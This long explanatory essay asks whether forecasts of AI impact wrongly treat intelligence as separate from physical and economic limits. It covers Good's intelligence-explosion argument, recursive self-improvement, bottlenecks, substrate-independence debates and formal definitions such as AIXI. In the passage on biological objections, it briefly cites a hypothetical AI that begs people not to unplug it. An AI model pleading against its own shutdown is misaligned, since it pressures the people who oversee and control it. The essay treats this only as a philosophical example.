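# Can intelligence be treated as separate from physical and economic reality in forecasts of AI impact?

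## What it means to treat intelligence as abstract

Many forecasts of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) treat intelligence as a quantity that engineers can increase and run on whatever hardware they have, and assume that more of it brings more discovery, economic growth and power. This assumption matters most in forecasts about superintelligence, or systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics answer that thinking requires electricity and chips, that discoveries need experiments, and that firms and laws change slowly even when they have intelligent advice. Forecasters reply that they have already accounted for these limits, or that enough intelligence can find ways around them. The dispute is about sixty years old, and the two sides are often arguing over different claims.

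### A charge and a reply

Like other critics, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that people discuss superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever a human can) as if they were philosophical thought experiments, and so forget that "computation is physical". He blames Oxford philosophy and the rationalist circles of the San Francisco Bay Area for this habit. A chip has to move information to the place where it combines it, and Dettmers thinks engineers have nearly run out of ways to do this more efficiently. He also argues more generally that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the resources the previous one took.

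He then applies the rule to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Such a system would need resources for every improvement, and the amount needed would still grow exponentially even if it used them better than humans do. He thinks it would fill gaps in what AI can do but never lead to runaway improvement. He writes that the usual account is wrong because it "treats intelligence as purely abstract".

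The essay contains two more complaints, and they are of a different sort. People who define AGI leave out physical work, which Dettmers calls the largest sector of the economy. They also overlook diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society after it exists, which in his view depends on implementation and adoption far more than on capability. A country could have unlimited electricity and no robots, or excellent robots and hospitals that refuse to buy them. So the one word "abstract" covers at least three omissions. What he does not dispute is that chips can do the kind of work brains do. He applies the same accounting to both: the calories a primate can find limit the size of its brain, and he expects digital machines to meet limits of the same kind soon. (In a post of January 2026, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, Dettmers disclosed that an AI model had produced over 95%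 of the essay's text from his dictation, so the argument deserves more attention than any single phrase in it.)

Even if the exponential rule holds, it does not settle the matter. Dettmers himself says that for years better chips supplied the exponential growth in computing power, so roughly linear spending produced linear progress. A runaway would need that growth to continue from some source. Dettmers says it won't, because he believes chips have stopped improving. That is a prediction about hardware, which engineers can check by measurement, and it does not show that anyone was confused about what intelligence is.

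In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander answered a similar accusation made on Twitter, that anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion must be a Platonist. An intelligence explosion is a form of recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. A Platonist is someone who thinks that abstract things exist independently of their examples.

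Alexander replied that nobody needs an essence of Strength to say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. The statement combines claims about free weights, boxing and grip, and it is useful because people who do well at one tend to do well at the others. Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger may each be better at different ones, in which case there is no objective answer to who is stronger. Intelligence works the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but nobody can rank him against Beethoven. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and compares it with a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

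The "bitter lesson" of his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers kept building expert knowledge into their programs by hand, and simpler programs with more training data and more compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems, kept outperforming them. Alexander calls the winning recipe a bigger "blob" and expects the pattern to continue, so his picture of AI progress depends on physical resources.

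Alexander successfully defends believers in an intelligence explosion against the charge that they treat intelligence as an essence, but he answers the complaint about resources less well. To show that an explosion makes sense, he imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Whoever opens it becomes stronger still, but the box is then empty, and a second round needs a second box. In his AI version, a system designs chips better than humans do, after which "we can make even bigger blobs of compute". Making them also requires a chip factory, a power supply and somebody willing to pay for both. Alexander can leave these out because he claims only that an explosion is coherent, but a forecaster who gives a date has to account for them.

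### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea is older than either essay. Its classic statement is a single paragraph by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
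3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but an intelligence explosion would also require somebody to build the new machine, power it and find out whether it works. Good's paragraph mentions none of these steps, and he doesn't ask whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

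Good's three steps are compatible with very different outcomes, depending on how long each round of redesign takes. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so any number of rounds fits within two years. If building and testing each machine adds six months, only sixteen rounds fit in the first ten years. Progress might still be astonishing if each round brings a large gain, but the time per round would level off at about six months. And if improvements get harder faster than the machines get better, each round takes longer than the last.

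Later writers tried to fill this gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, restated the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question about growth rates, asking how much a mind gains when it makes a "cognitive reinvestment" in itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the feedback from automated AI research could outrun diminishing returns, and judge from the evidence that it could. In these works, the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow depends on a quantity that researchers can try to estimate.

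Good considered the physical requirements of machine intelligence. He wrote in the 1965 paper that a builder of artificial intelligence must represent meaning in some physical form, and that the hardware would probably have to do an enormous number of things in parallel. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had tried to estimate the cost of the first machine. He started from the human cerebral cortex, with about ten billion neurons and about a hundred branches on each, but allowed that this might lead to an overestimate because electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons. He guessed that in 1978 engineers would start with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, reach that of a baby at many times the expense, and then get to a baby Newton for a small percentage more.

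He counted the inputs to the first machine with some care, but stopped counting once the machine took over the designing. From then on, he expected "giant strides every month" on problems such as those of medicine. An editor of the volume added the caveat that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

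### Complements, bottlenecks and returns

Economists would describe that editor's worry in terms of complements and substitutes. Two inputs are complements if each is worth little without the other, like a left shoe and a right shoe. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating a house. Many pairs fall in between. A good geologist finds oil with fewer drill holes than a bad one, so her skill replaces some of the drilling, but she still needs a drill to find any oil.

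Returns to intelligence are how much more a person or system achieves when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. They vary widely between tasks. Extra intelligence soon stops helping in noughts and crosses, because any adult can learn never to lose, but in chess it keeps helping up to a much higher level.

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits total output when the others grow. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. A system that finished the laboratory work in an afternoon would cut the total from twelve years to about eight. A more intelligent system would save almost no more time unless it also shortened the trials. In general, if the slow step takes up a share *s* of the original time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*s* times as fast. Here *s* is two thirds, so the process can become at most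 one and a half times as fast.

### Four claims that travel together

"Treating intelligence as abstract" can mean accepting any of four claims. The names below are coinages for convenience and not terms from the literature.

The substrate claim is that the same intelligence can run on different materials, such as neurons or silicon. Philosophers usually call this substrate independence. For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator both get 56 from seven times eight. Intelligence here means what a system can do, not whether it is conscious, because forecasts of discovery, growth and power concern what systems do. Good made the same distinction in 1962. To people who said that a machine could have no motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain, he answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, though he added that machines might feel something after all.

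The body claim is that a system can become intelligent and have large effects without a body of its own. For example, a program that answers tax questions by email can change how much tax thousands of people pay.

According to the resource claim, more intelligence can substitute for energy, compute, data, experiments, capital or time. For example, a delivery company with a better route planner uses less fuel to deliver the same parcels.

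The institution claim is that laws, firms, customs and human approval will not greatly slow what a sufficiently intelligent system can do. Someone who holds it expects hospitals to adopt a better diagnostic program within months, despite their purchasing rules and their lawyers' concerns about liability.

Good's short 1962 piece contains a version of all four. He describes electronic parts that do the work of neurons, robots whose "brains" sit in a central machine, and medicine that advances by the month. He also describes an American and a Russian machine that meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to merge, which he thought could lead to world government. These predictions are easy to read as a single vision, to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

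Treating intelligence as abstract can mean several different claims, and some can be true while others are false. Intelligence might not depend on its substrate, so that a mind could run perfectly well on silicon, but institutions could still limit its impact if its drug needed a decade of clinical trials before anyone could buy it. If only living brains could be intelligent, greater intelligence could still reduce the need for resources, since cleverer people might get more out of each experiment. Good considered this case and wrote that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred men and women. Physical limits could also remain after institutional ones were removed, since a system without hands would still need somebody to lay the bricks even if a government abolished every permit.

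Evidence for the claims can be hard to separate, even though they are logically independent. A clinical trial takes years partly because the law requires it and partly because patients take years to get better or worse. Abolishing the regulator would remove only the legal delay. The remaining delay falls under the resource claim, and depends on whether a cleverer system could learn as much from fewer patients or a shorter wait.

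### Weak and strong forms

Each of these claims has a weak form, in which intelligence can ease the limit, and a strong form, in which the limit does not bind at all.

| Claim | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Other materials can support much of what brains do, at some cost | The material makes no difference to what a system can do |
| Body | A system without a body can learn a great deal, and can act through people and borrowed machines | Having no body costs it nothing |
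| Resource | A cleverer system gets more from each chip, experiment or dollar | A clever enough system is never short of them |
| Institution | A capable system can shorten approval and adoption | Approval and adoption cause no delay that matters |

Critics often attack the strong form, while the forecasters they have in mind hold the weak one. Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy because it assumes that intelligence can improve itself "without bound", but Good's intelligence explosion only required machines to leave humans far behind. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a milder version of the same problem. It lists limits of compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, and says that AI will run into them "quite soon". Hardly anyone denies that such limits exist, so the objection depends on "quite soon",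 and listing the limits doesn't show when AI will reach them.

A more careful critic is much closer to the other side. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes a model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, co-author of the paper on automated AI research. The writer acknowledges that Davidson already names two of the obstacles the post stresses, including that software progress may become much harder. The writer still expects self-improvement to have "somewhat less" effect than Davidson does, mostly because things take longer than people think.

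Venkatesh Rao, in turn, accuses AGI theorists in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* of a motte-and-bailey, which means retreating to a modest claim under attack and returning to the bold one afterwards. Some of them probably do this, and the vocabulary makes it easy. A forecaster who writes that AI "will accelerate medicine" has committed to neither form of the resource claim. A critic could test a more specific forecast, such as that eight years of trials will shrink to three.

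## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence can run on different materials

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether intelligence can run on different materials, mostly because they wanted to know what a mind is. Many of the best-known arguments on both sides concern conscious experience, whereas forecasts of AI's impact depend only on what a system can do.

### The case for the substrate claim

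In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that mental states are brain states, so that pain is a particular kind of activity in nerve cells. Hilary Putnam objected in the 1960s that an octopus can presumably be hungry or in pain, although its nervous system is very different from a human one. If a person and an octopus can share a mental state, that state can't be identical to one kind of brain activity. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

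Putnam's alternative was functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Thirst, for instance, is the state that a lack of water causes, that makes an animal look for a drink, and that ends once the animal has drunk. Anything with a state in that role is thirsty, whatever it is made of.

Functionalism is a theory of both behaviour and experience, but its account of experience is far more controversial. Someone can doubt that a machine in a state that functions like thirst would feel thirsty and still agree that it would look for water.

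The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro criticize multiple realizability even as a claim about behaviour. They argue that two systems realize the same function differently only if they do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and that human and octopus vision fail this test. A forecaster can accept this argument, because a program that takes over a radiologist's work has to find the tumours but doesn't have to see them the way a radiologist does.

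Another argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any other machine of its type can. The physicist Max Tegmark concludes that computation is substrate independent. To extend this conclusion to intelligence, he must also assume that the abilities in question are computable. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023) treats this as an open question and describes AI research as an attempt to find out how much of cognition is computable. He finds none of the published arguments that some of cognition is not computable convincing.

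The most famous thought experiment in this debate comes from David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a brain bit by bit:

1. Replace one neuron in a conscious person's brain with a chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did.
2. Repeat this until no neurons remain. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the person behaves as before throughout and still claims to be conscious.
3. It is implausible that experience would vanish with the loss of one neuron, or fade while the person sincerely reports no change.
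4. So the silicon brain is conscious.

The conclusion is about experience. So is the passage from Chalmers that Poczobut uses as an epigraph to *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* (Is Consciousness Independent of Its Substrate?). Chalmers writes there that the brain's abstract causal organisation gives rise to consciousness and that many materials could have that organisation. Chalmers stipulates the claim about behaviour in the first step and doesn't argue for it. The argument therefore gives no reason to believe that chips can do what neurons do, which is the claim a forecast depends on.

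In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) doubts that silicon chips could replace neurons in a brain. The chips are much bigger than the groups of neurons they would replace, their timing is different, and they run on electricity instead of glucose. He compares them with artificial hearts, which surgeons still used only as temporary replacements decades after the Jarvik heart was first implanted in a person in 1982. These are serious obstacles to an operation on a living brain, but a data centre doesn't have the same limits on size.

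### Thagard's objection from energy

Thagard's main argument is more general. He argues that real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on material substrates and substrate independence is false. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A. He concedes that the argument is not strictly deductive, because A may depend on B and B on C without A depending on C. He supports both premises with evidence. For the first, he notes that human ancestors could grow larger brains once cooking gave them more energy from the same food. For the second, he notes that neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons work, use less energy than ordinary chips on some tasks.

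Functionalists answer that two materials can support the same kind of intelligence even if one needs more energy to do so. Thagard's evidence about chips relies on a similar assumption, since comparing the energy that two kinds of hardware need for the same task makes sense only if both can do the task. He writes that his argument leaves artificial intelligence possible, and that substrate independence fails in important cases but not in all.

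Speed can still determine what a system can do, because a system that is too slow to meet a task's deadline can't do the task. Thagard mentions a neural network made of toilet paper, which would be too slow and fragile to be useful. He also points out that an animal that recognises predators too slowly will not survive.

Cost imposes similar limits. Suppose a chip-based system can do everything a good engineer does. Firms might run millions of copies if it costs ten dollars an hour, but at ten thousand dollars an hour they will save it for the few problems worth that much. The substrate claim is true in both cases, but the economic effects are very different.

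So Thagard's case is good against the strong form of the claim, which Tegmark sums up as "matter doesn't matter", but poor against the weak form. Thagard cites a 2020 estimate that a neural network the size of a human brain would draw half a gigawatt on conventional computers, whereas a brain needs about 20 watts. That gap would be decisive if engineers had to reproduce the brain neuron by neuron, but it matters much less for a machine that gets similar results by a different method.

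### Software that cannot leave its hardware

Ordinary computers keep software and hardware separate so that one program can run on many machines, but this separation uses energy. According to *Is the mind a program?*, a post on LessWrong, a system becomes more efficient as its hardware becomes more specialised to its software, and neuromorphic computers can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional processors. Natural selection also builds new mechanisms from whatever already exists, so the post argues that a brain's levels are probably thoroughly entangled.

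The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru develop this idea in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, published online in 2025. According to a summary reposted by New Savanna (2025), they argue that the brain mixes discrete spikes with continuous chemical and electrical fields, and that its processes at different scales are so closely coupled that the algorithm can't be separated from its physical implementation. Their own short account in Research in Estonia, *Biological computation* (2026), presents this as a third position between functionalism and the view that consciousness is inseparable from living brains and bodies. In their view, the brain computes, but the physical properties of its tissue are part of the computation.

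If they are right, nobody can separate the brain's algorithm from its tissue and run it on a laptop. But a laptop might still do the same job with a different algorithm. Similarly, a bird's flapping wings produce lift and thrust together, and nobody can remove the thrust and keep the rest of the motion. Aeroplanes still fly, using rigid wings for lift and engines for thrust.

Milinkovic himself distinguishes consciousness from performance. He told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, that scaling up current AI systems improves their performance but would not make them conscious, and that synthetic consciousness, if it is possible, will need new kinds of hardware. His objection does bear on one kind of forecast, in which engineers scan a human brain and run the copy as software. If the levels are inseparable, the copy has to include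 much of the chemistry, which makes it more expensive and probably later. Forecasts about systems that learn from data don't depend on such a copy. (The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has a broader complaint, which he calls "computational dualism": people talk about intelligent software as though its behaviour did not depend on the hardware that interprets it.)

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes the same trade-off in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). He calls ordinary digital computation "immortal" because a network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, and anyone can copy these to a new machine when the old one breaks. In "mortal" computation, the network learns to exploit the quirks of one particular piece of analogue hardware. Its weights are useless on any other device, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware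 fails. In return, the hardware could be much cheaper to make and use far less energy. People are mortal in this sense too, and like them, such a network can pass on what it knows only by teaching, which here means that another network learns to imitate its outputs.

Hinton's distinction describes a trade-off between energy efficiency and ease of copying. Digital systems use more power than brains, but a developer who has trained one can run thousands of copies, and the copies can pool what they learn by sharing weights. In a 2023 lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Hinton argued that this might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence. Forecasters cannot assume both low power use and easy copying. If developers turned to mortal hardware to save electricity, they would lose the easy copying that makes a sudden population of artificial researchers seem plausible.

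### Lerchner and the abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) argues against the idea of computation that functionalists rely on. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says his findings do not represent his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

Lerchner starts with the voltages in a chip, which vary continuously. Someone has to decide which voltages count as zero and which as one. A drift from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but if both values count as the same symbol, the computation stays the same. Lerchner concludes that computation is a description of a physical process and requires a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences who assigns the symbols and their meanings. The abstraction fallacy is to mistake that description for something in the machine itself. He argues that because computation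 presupposes an agent with experiences, more computation can't create one.

He therefore distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A chip can simulate photosynthesis in perfect detail without making any glucose, and he thinks a computer could likewise simulate a brain without having any experiences. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program.

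*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers a functionalist reply. It grants that a simulation is not automatically the real thing, but argues that a machine has a causal organisation that does not depend on how anyone labels its states. Researchers can study this organisation by changing one part and observing how the others respond. On this view, if a machine has the organisation that grounds consciousness, its material alone is no reason to deny that it is conscious. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop (2026) sides with Lerchner, though he traces the argument to earlier critics such as John Searle. He thinks that more careful accounts of computation still depend on an outside observer.

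Forecasters don't have to settle this debate. Lerchner says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because of what the symbol means. If so, the machine produces the same output whether or not he is right that it has no experience. He expects artificial general intelligence to be "a powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool", which could still have very large effects.

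His photosynthesis example also applies less well to thinking. Rapaport argues that an emulation of an information process can be a real instance of that process. A simulated leaf makes no glucose, but if a simulated mathematician writes down a valid proof, the result is a real proof. The same is true of computer programs and drug designs, though someone still has to manufacture and test the drugs.

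Other objections from biology are also about experience. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth asks whether AI could be conscious as well as intelligent, and argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs people not to unplug it. They call it "at best a functional mimic", with no experience of its own. But a perfect functional mimic of a good chemist would discover the same drugs as the chemist, even if it experienced nothing.

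Conscious experience would matter to AI's impact if some task required it. Thagard hints at this when he says that AI will have to duplicate or work around what imagery, emotion and conscious experience contribute to human thought. Lerchner believes that AI lacks the building blocks of real imagination but simulates the rules for combining them "flawlessly", so it is unclear what an unconscious system couldn't do. Critics who think such a task exists should name it so that engineers can try to build a machine that does it.

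### A claimed mathematical impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), make a much stronger claim. They say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a human. If their argument is sound, it rules out the capable machines that the forecasts are about. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The only way to build an artificial general intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
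2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system has interacting parts whose behaviour depends on a long history and cannot be averaged without losing information. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine.

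Rapaport replies that the third step confuses two meanings of "cannot". It might mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion requires the second meaning, but he thinks their evidence supports only the first. They give Turing's halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about brains. They say the necessary mathematics would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority.

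Rapaport also rejects the first step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result. Similarly, an artificial intelligence only has to get within the range of human ability, which it can do without copying how any particular human thinks. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition requires only that a machine cope with problems about as adequately as people do. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

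They argue that an approximate model would not be good enough, because any approximation of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. That is a good reason not to expect a model to predict one particular brain for long. But a weather model can produce realistic weather even if it can't predict whether it will rain on a given day two months from now. Similarly, an artificial chemist has to do good chemistry, which doesn't require predicting what a particular human chemist will think.

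One of their claims could be tested more directly. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, although he denied that it understood them and doubted that statistical learning would be enough without other methods. His reply exposes gaps in their proof of impossibility, but it doesn't show that anyone will succeed in building the machine.

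### What the substrate claim leaves open

Accepting that intelligence can run on different materials removes one reason to think powerful AI is impossible, but it doesn't establish when such AI will arrive. People who agree on this claim can still make very different forecasts. Neither Good nor Dettmers doubts that electronic parts can do the work of neurons, yet Good expected an intelligence explosion and Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy.

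The claim that intelligence can run on different materials doesn't settle when AI will arrive, how fast it will work or how large its effect will be. The date depends on when somebody finds methods that work and can afford the chips to run them. An artificial scientist might need a minute or a month for the same problem. The size of the effect depends on how many copies people can run and what the copies can do with their answers.

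Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine trying to build a more intelligent machine would need human help, at least in the early stages, and would have to persuade people to provide it. This argument doesn't depend on their mathematics. It applies even if silicon can support any thought a brain can have, because someone would still have to order the hardware.

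## Formal definitions of intelligence and what they leave out

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically, so that one scale could cover people, animals and machines. The best-known definition scores a system only by what it achieves, and its inventors deliberately left out how much computation the system uses. It is probably the purest example of treating intelligence as abstract.

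### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed many expert definitions of intelligence into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

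The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
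- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine" (a computer that can run any program).
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula is a weighted sum of an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher.

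The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A definition without it needs some other weighting, because infinitely many environments can't all be given equal weight.

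The formula has no term for energy, compute or thinking time. The environment stays paused until the agent makes its next move, so a system that needs a century and a power station for each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly on a watch battery. Real environments keep changing while an agent thinks, as Thagard pointed out about animals and predators.

Legg and Hutter knew of definitions that include limited resources and called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they apply to every agent anyway. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. These are good reasons to leave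 resource use out of a definition, but not out of a forecast. Legg and Hutter themselves describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of compute as a key goal of AI research. Their score does reflect one scarce input, experience, because an agent that needs a lot of it to learn collects less reward on the way.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier. At each turn it would do the following:

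1. Start with every computable environment, weighted by simplicity as in the formula.
2. Give more weight to the environments that predicted what has happened so far, and less to the others.
3. Work out the expected future reward of each available action across all these environments, assuming that it continues to choose as well as possible.
4. Take the best action, and repeat with the new observation and reward.

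Nobody can build it. The weights depend on K, and finding the shortest program for something means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those never stop running, and Turing's halting proof implies that no general method can identify them. Even if K were known, the third step would take too much computation. With only two actions and two possible responses per turn, looking 50 turns ahead means considering about 10^30 sequences.

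For some uncomputable quantities, a program can still keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can do this for AIXI's choices. One obstacle is that it is very hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. If the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and its designers define future reward slightly differently, a program can approach the answer, but nobody can tell when the program has run for long enough. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe a similar problem with the intelligence score, which is "only asymptotically computable" and therefore hard to turn into a practical test.

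### Two machines, two rankings

A small example shows how much the score also depends on the reference machine. Lefty is an agent that always presses the left button, and Righty always presses the right one. In the "left-reward" environment, an agent whose first press is left gets the full reward of 1, and an agent whose first press is right never gets any reward. The "right-reward" environment is the reverse.

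Machine A is an ordinary reference machine with an added one-bit program for "left pays", which makes every other program one bit longer. "Left pays" has a weight of ½, and all other environments together have less than ½. Lefty therefore scores at least ½ and Righty less than ½, whatever happens in the other environments. Machine B has a one-bit program for "right pays" instead.

| Reference machine | Environment with the one-bit program | Lefty's score | Righty's score |
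|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left pays | At least ½ | Below ½ |
| B | Right pays | Below ½ | At least ½ |

The agents are the same in both rows, and each machine can run anything the other can. Only the lengths of the programs differ.

The example adapts a construction from Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, and that an AIXI designed around one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

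In pure prediction, a good learner recovers from a bad start, because switching reference machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent that must act may not recover, because it sees only the results of what it tries. Suppose AIXI's prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from some routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, AIXI will never depart from it, and so will never get the evidence that would correct the prior.

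How damaging the result is depends on which machines count as reasonable. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs "unnatural", although nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They proved that no ranking holds for every machine, but left open whether rankings would differ much between reasonable machines.

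Ranking all possible agents requires deciding which environments matter, just as comparing the strength of Mike Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger requires deciding which feats of strength matter. A forecaster of drug discovery should give weight to laboratory problems, even if they take many bits to describe.

### Bennett's computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that this result is a symptom of the larger mistake he calls computational dualism. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, writes f1 for a piece of software, f2 for the hardware that interprets it, and f3 for the environment in which it pursues its goals. What the system achieves is f3(f2(f1)). A claim about the performance of f1 alone is therefore incomplete, in the same way that a recipe doesn't determine how dinner tastes without an oven and somebody to eat it. The name alludes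 to Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind steered the body through the pineal gland. (He also denies that Hinton's "immortal" computation exists, because software is only a configuration of hardware.)

Bennett is right about the formula, but Leike and Hutter's theorem supports his argument less than he suggests. Their reference machine defines how simplicity is measured, which determines AIXI's initial beliefs and how the examiner weights the environments. It is separate from the chip that runs the program, so an engineer could move an agent from one computer to another without changing its initial beliefs.

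Because ordinary computers keep software and hardware separate, f2 makes little difference to the output. A chess program picks the same move on two laptops if it searches equally far on both, though it may lose a timed game on the slower one. So claims about software alone are fairly safe when they concern which answers a program can reach, but not when they concern its speed or cost.

### His upper bound and its assumptions

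Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On this view, when someone does a sum on paper, the pen and paper are part of the thinking. He combines this with pancomputationalism, which holds that everything is a computational system, and writes f2(f3(f1)) instead. f2 stands for the laws of nature, which run the environment, and the mind is part of that environment.

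Bennett's formal model begins with states of the world. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. A particular body or computer can work with only some facts, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, and a policy is a constraint on how the system gets from inputs to outputs. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples, and argues that the best way to do this is to choose the "weakest" correct policy, the one that leaves the most possibilities open. For example, someone who has watched three people boil a kettle with their right hands should learn to press the switch without concluding that they must use their right hand.

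Bennett's upper bound for a given task comes from choosing the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies, and then the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. A vocabulary that contained every possible fact would do best, but a physical system has only a finite one, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

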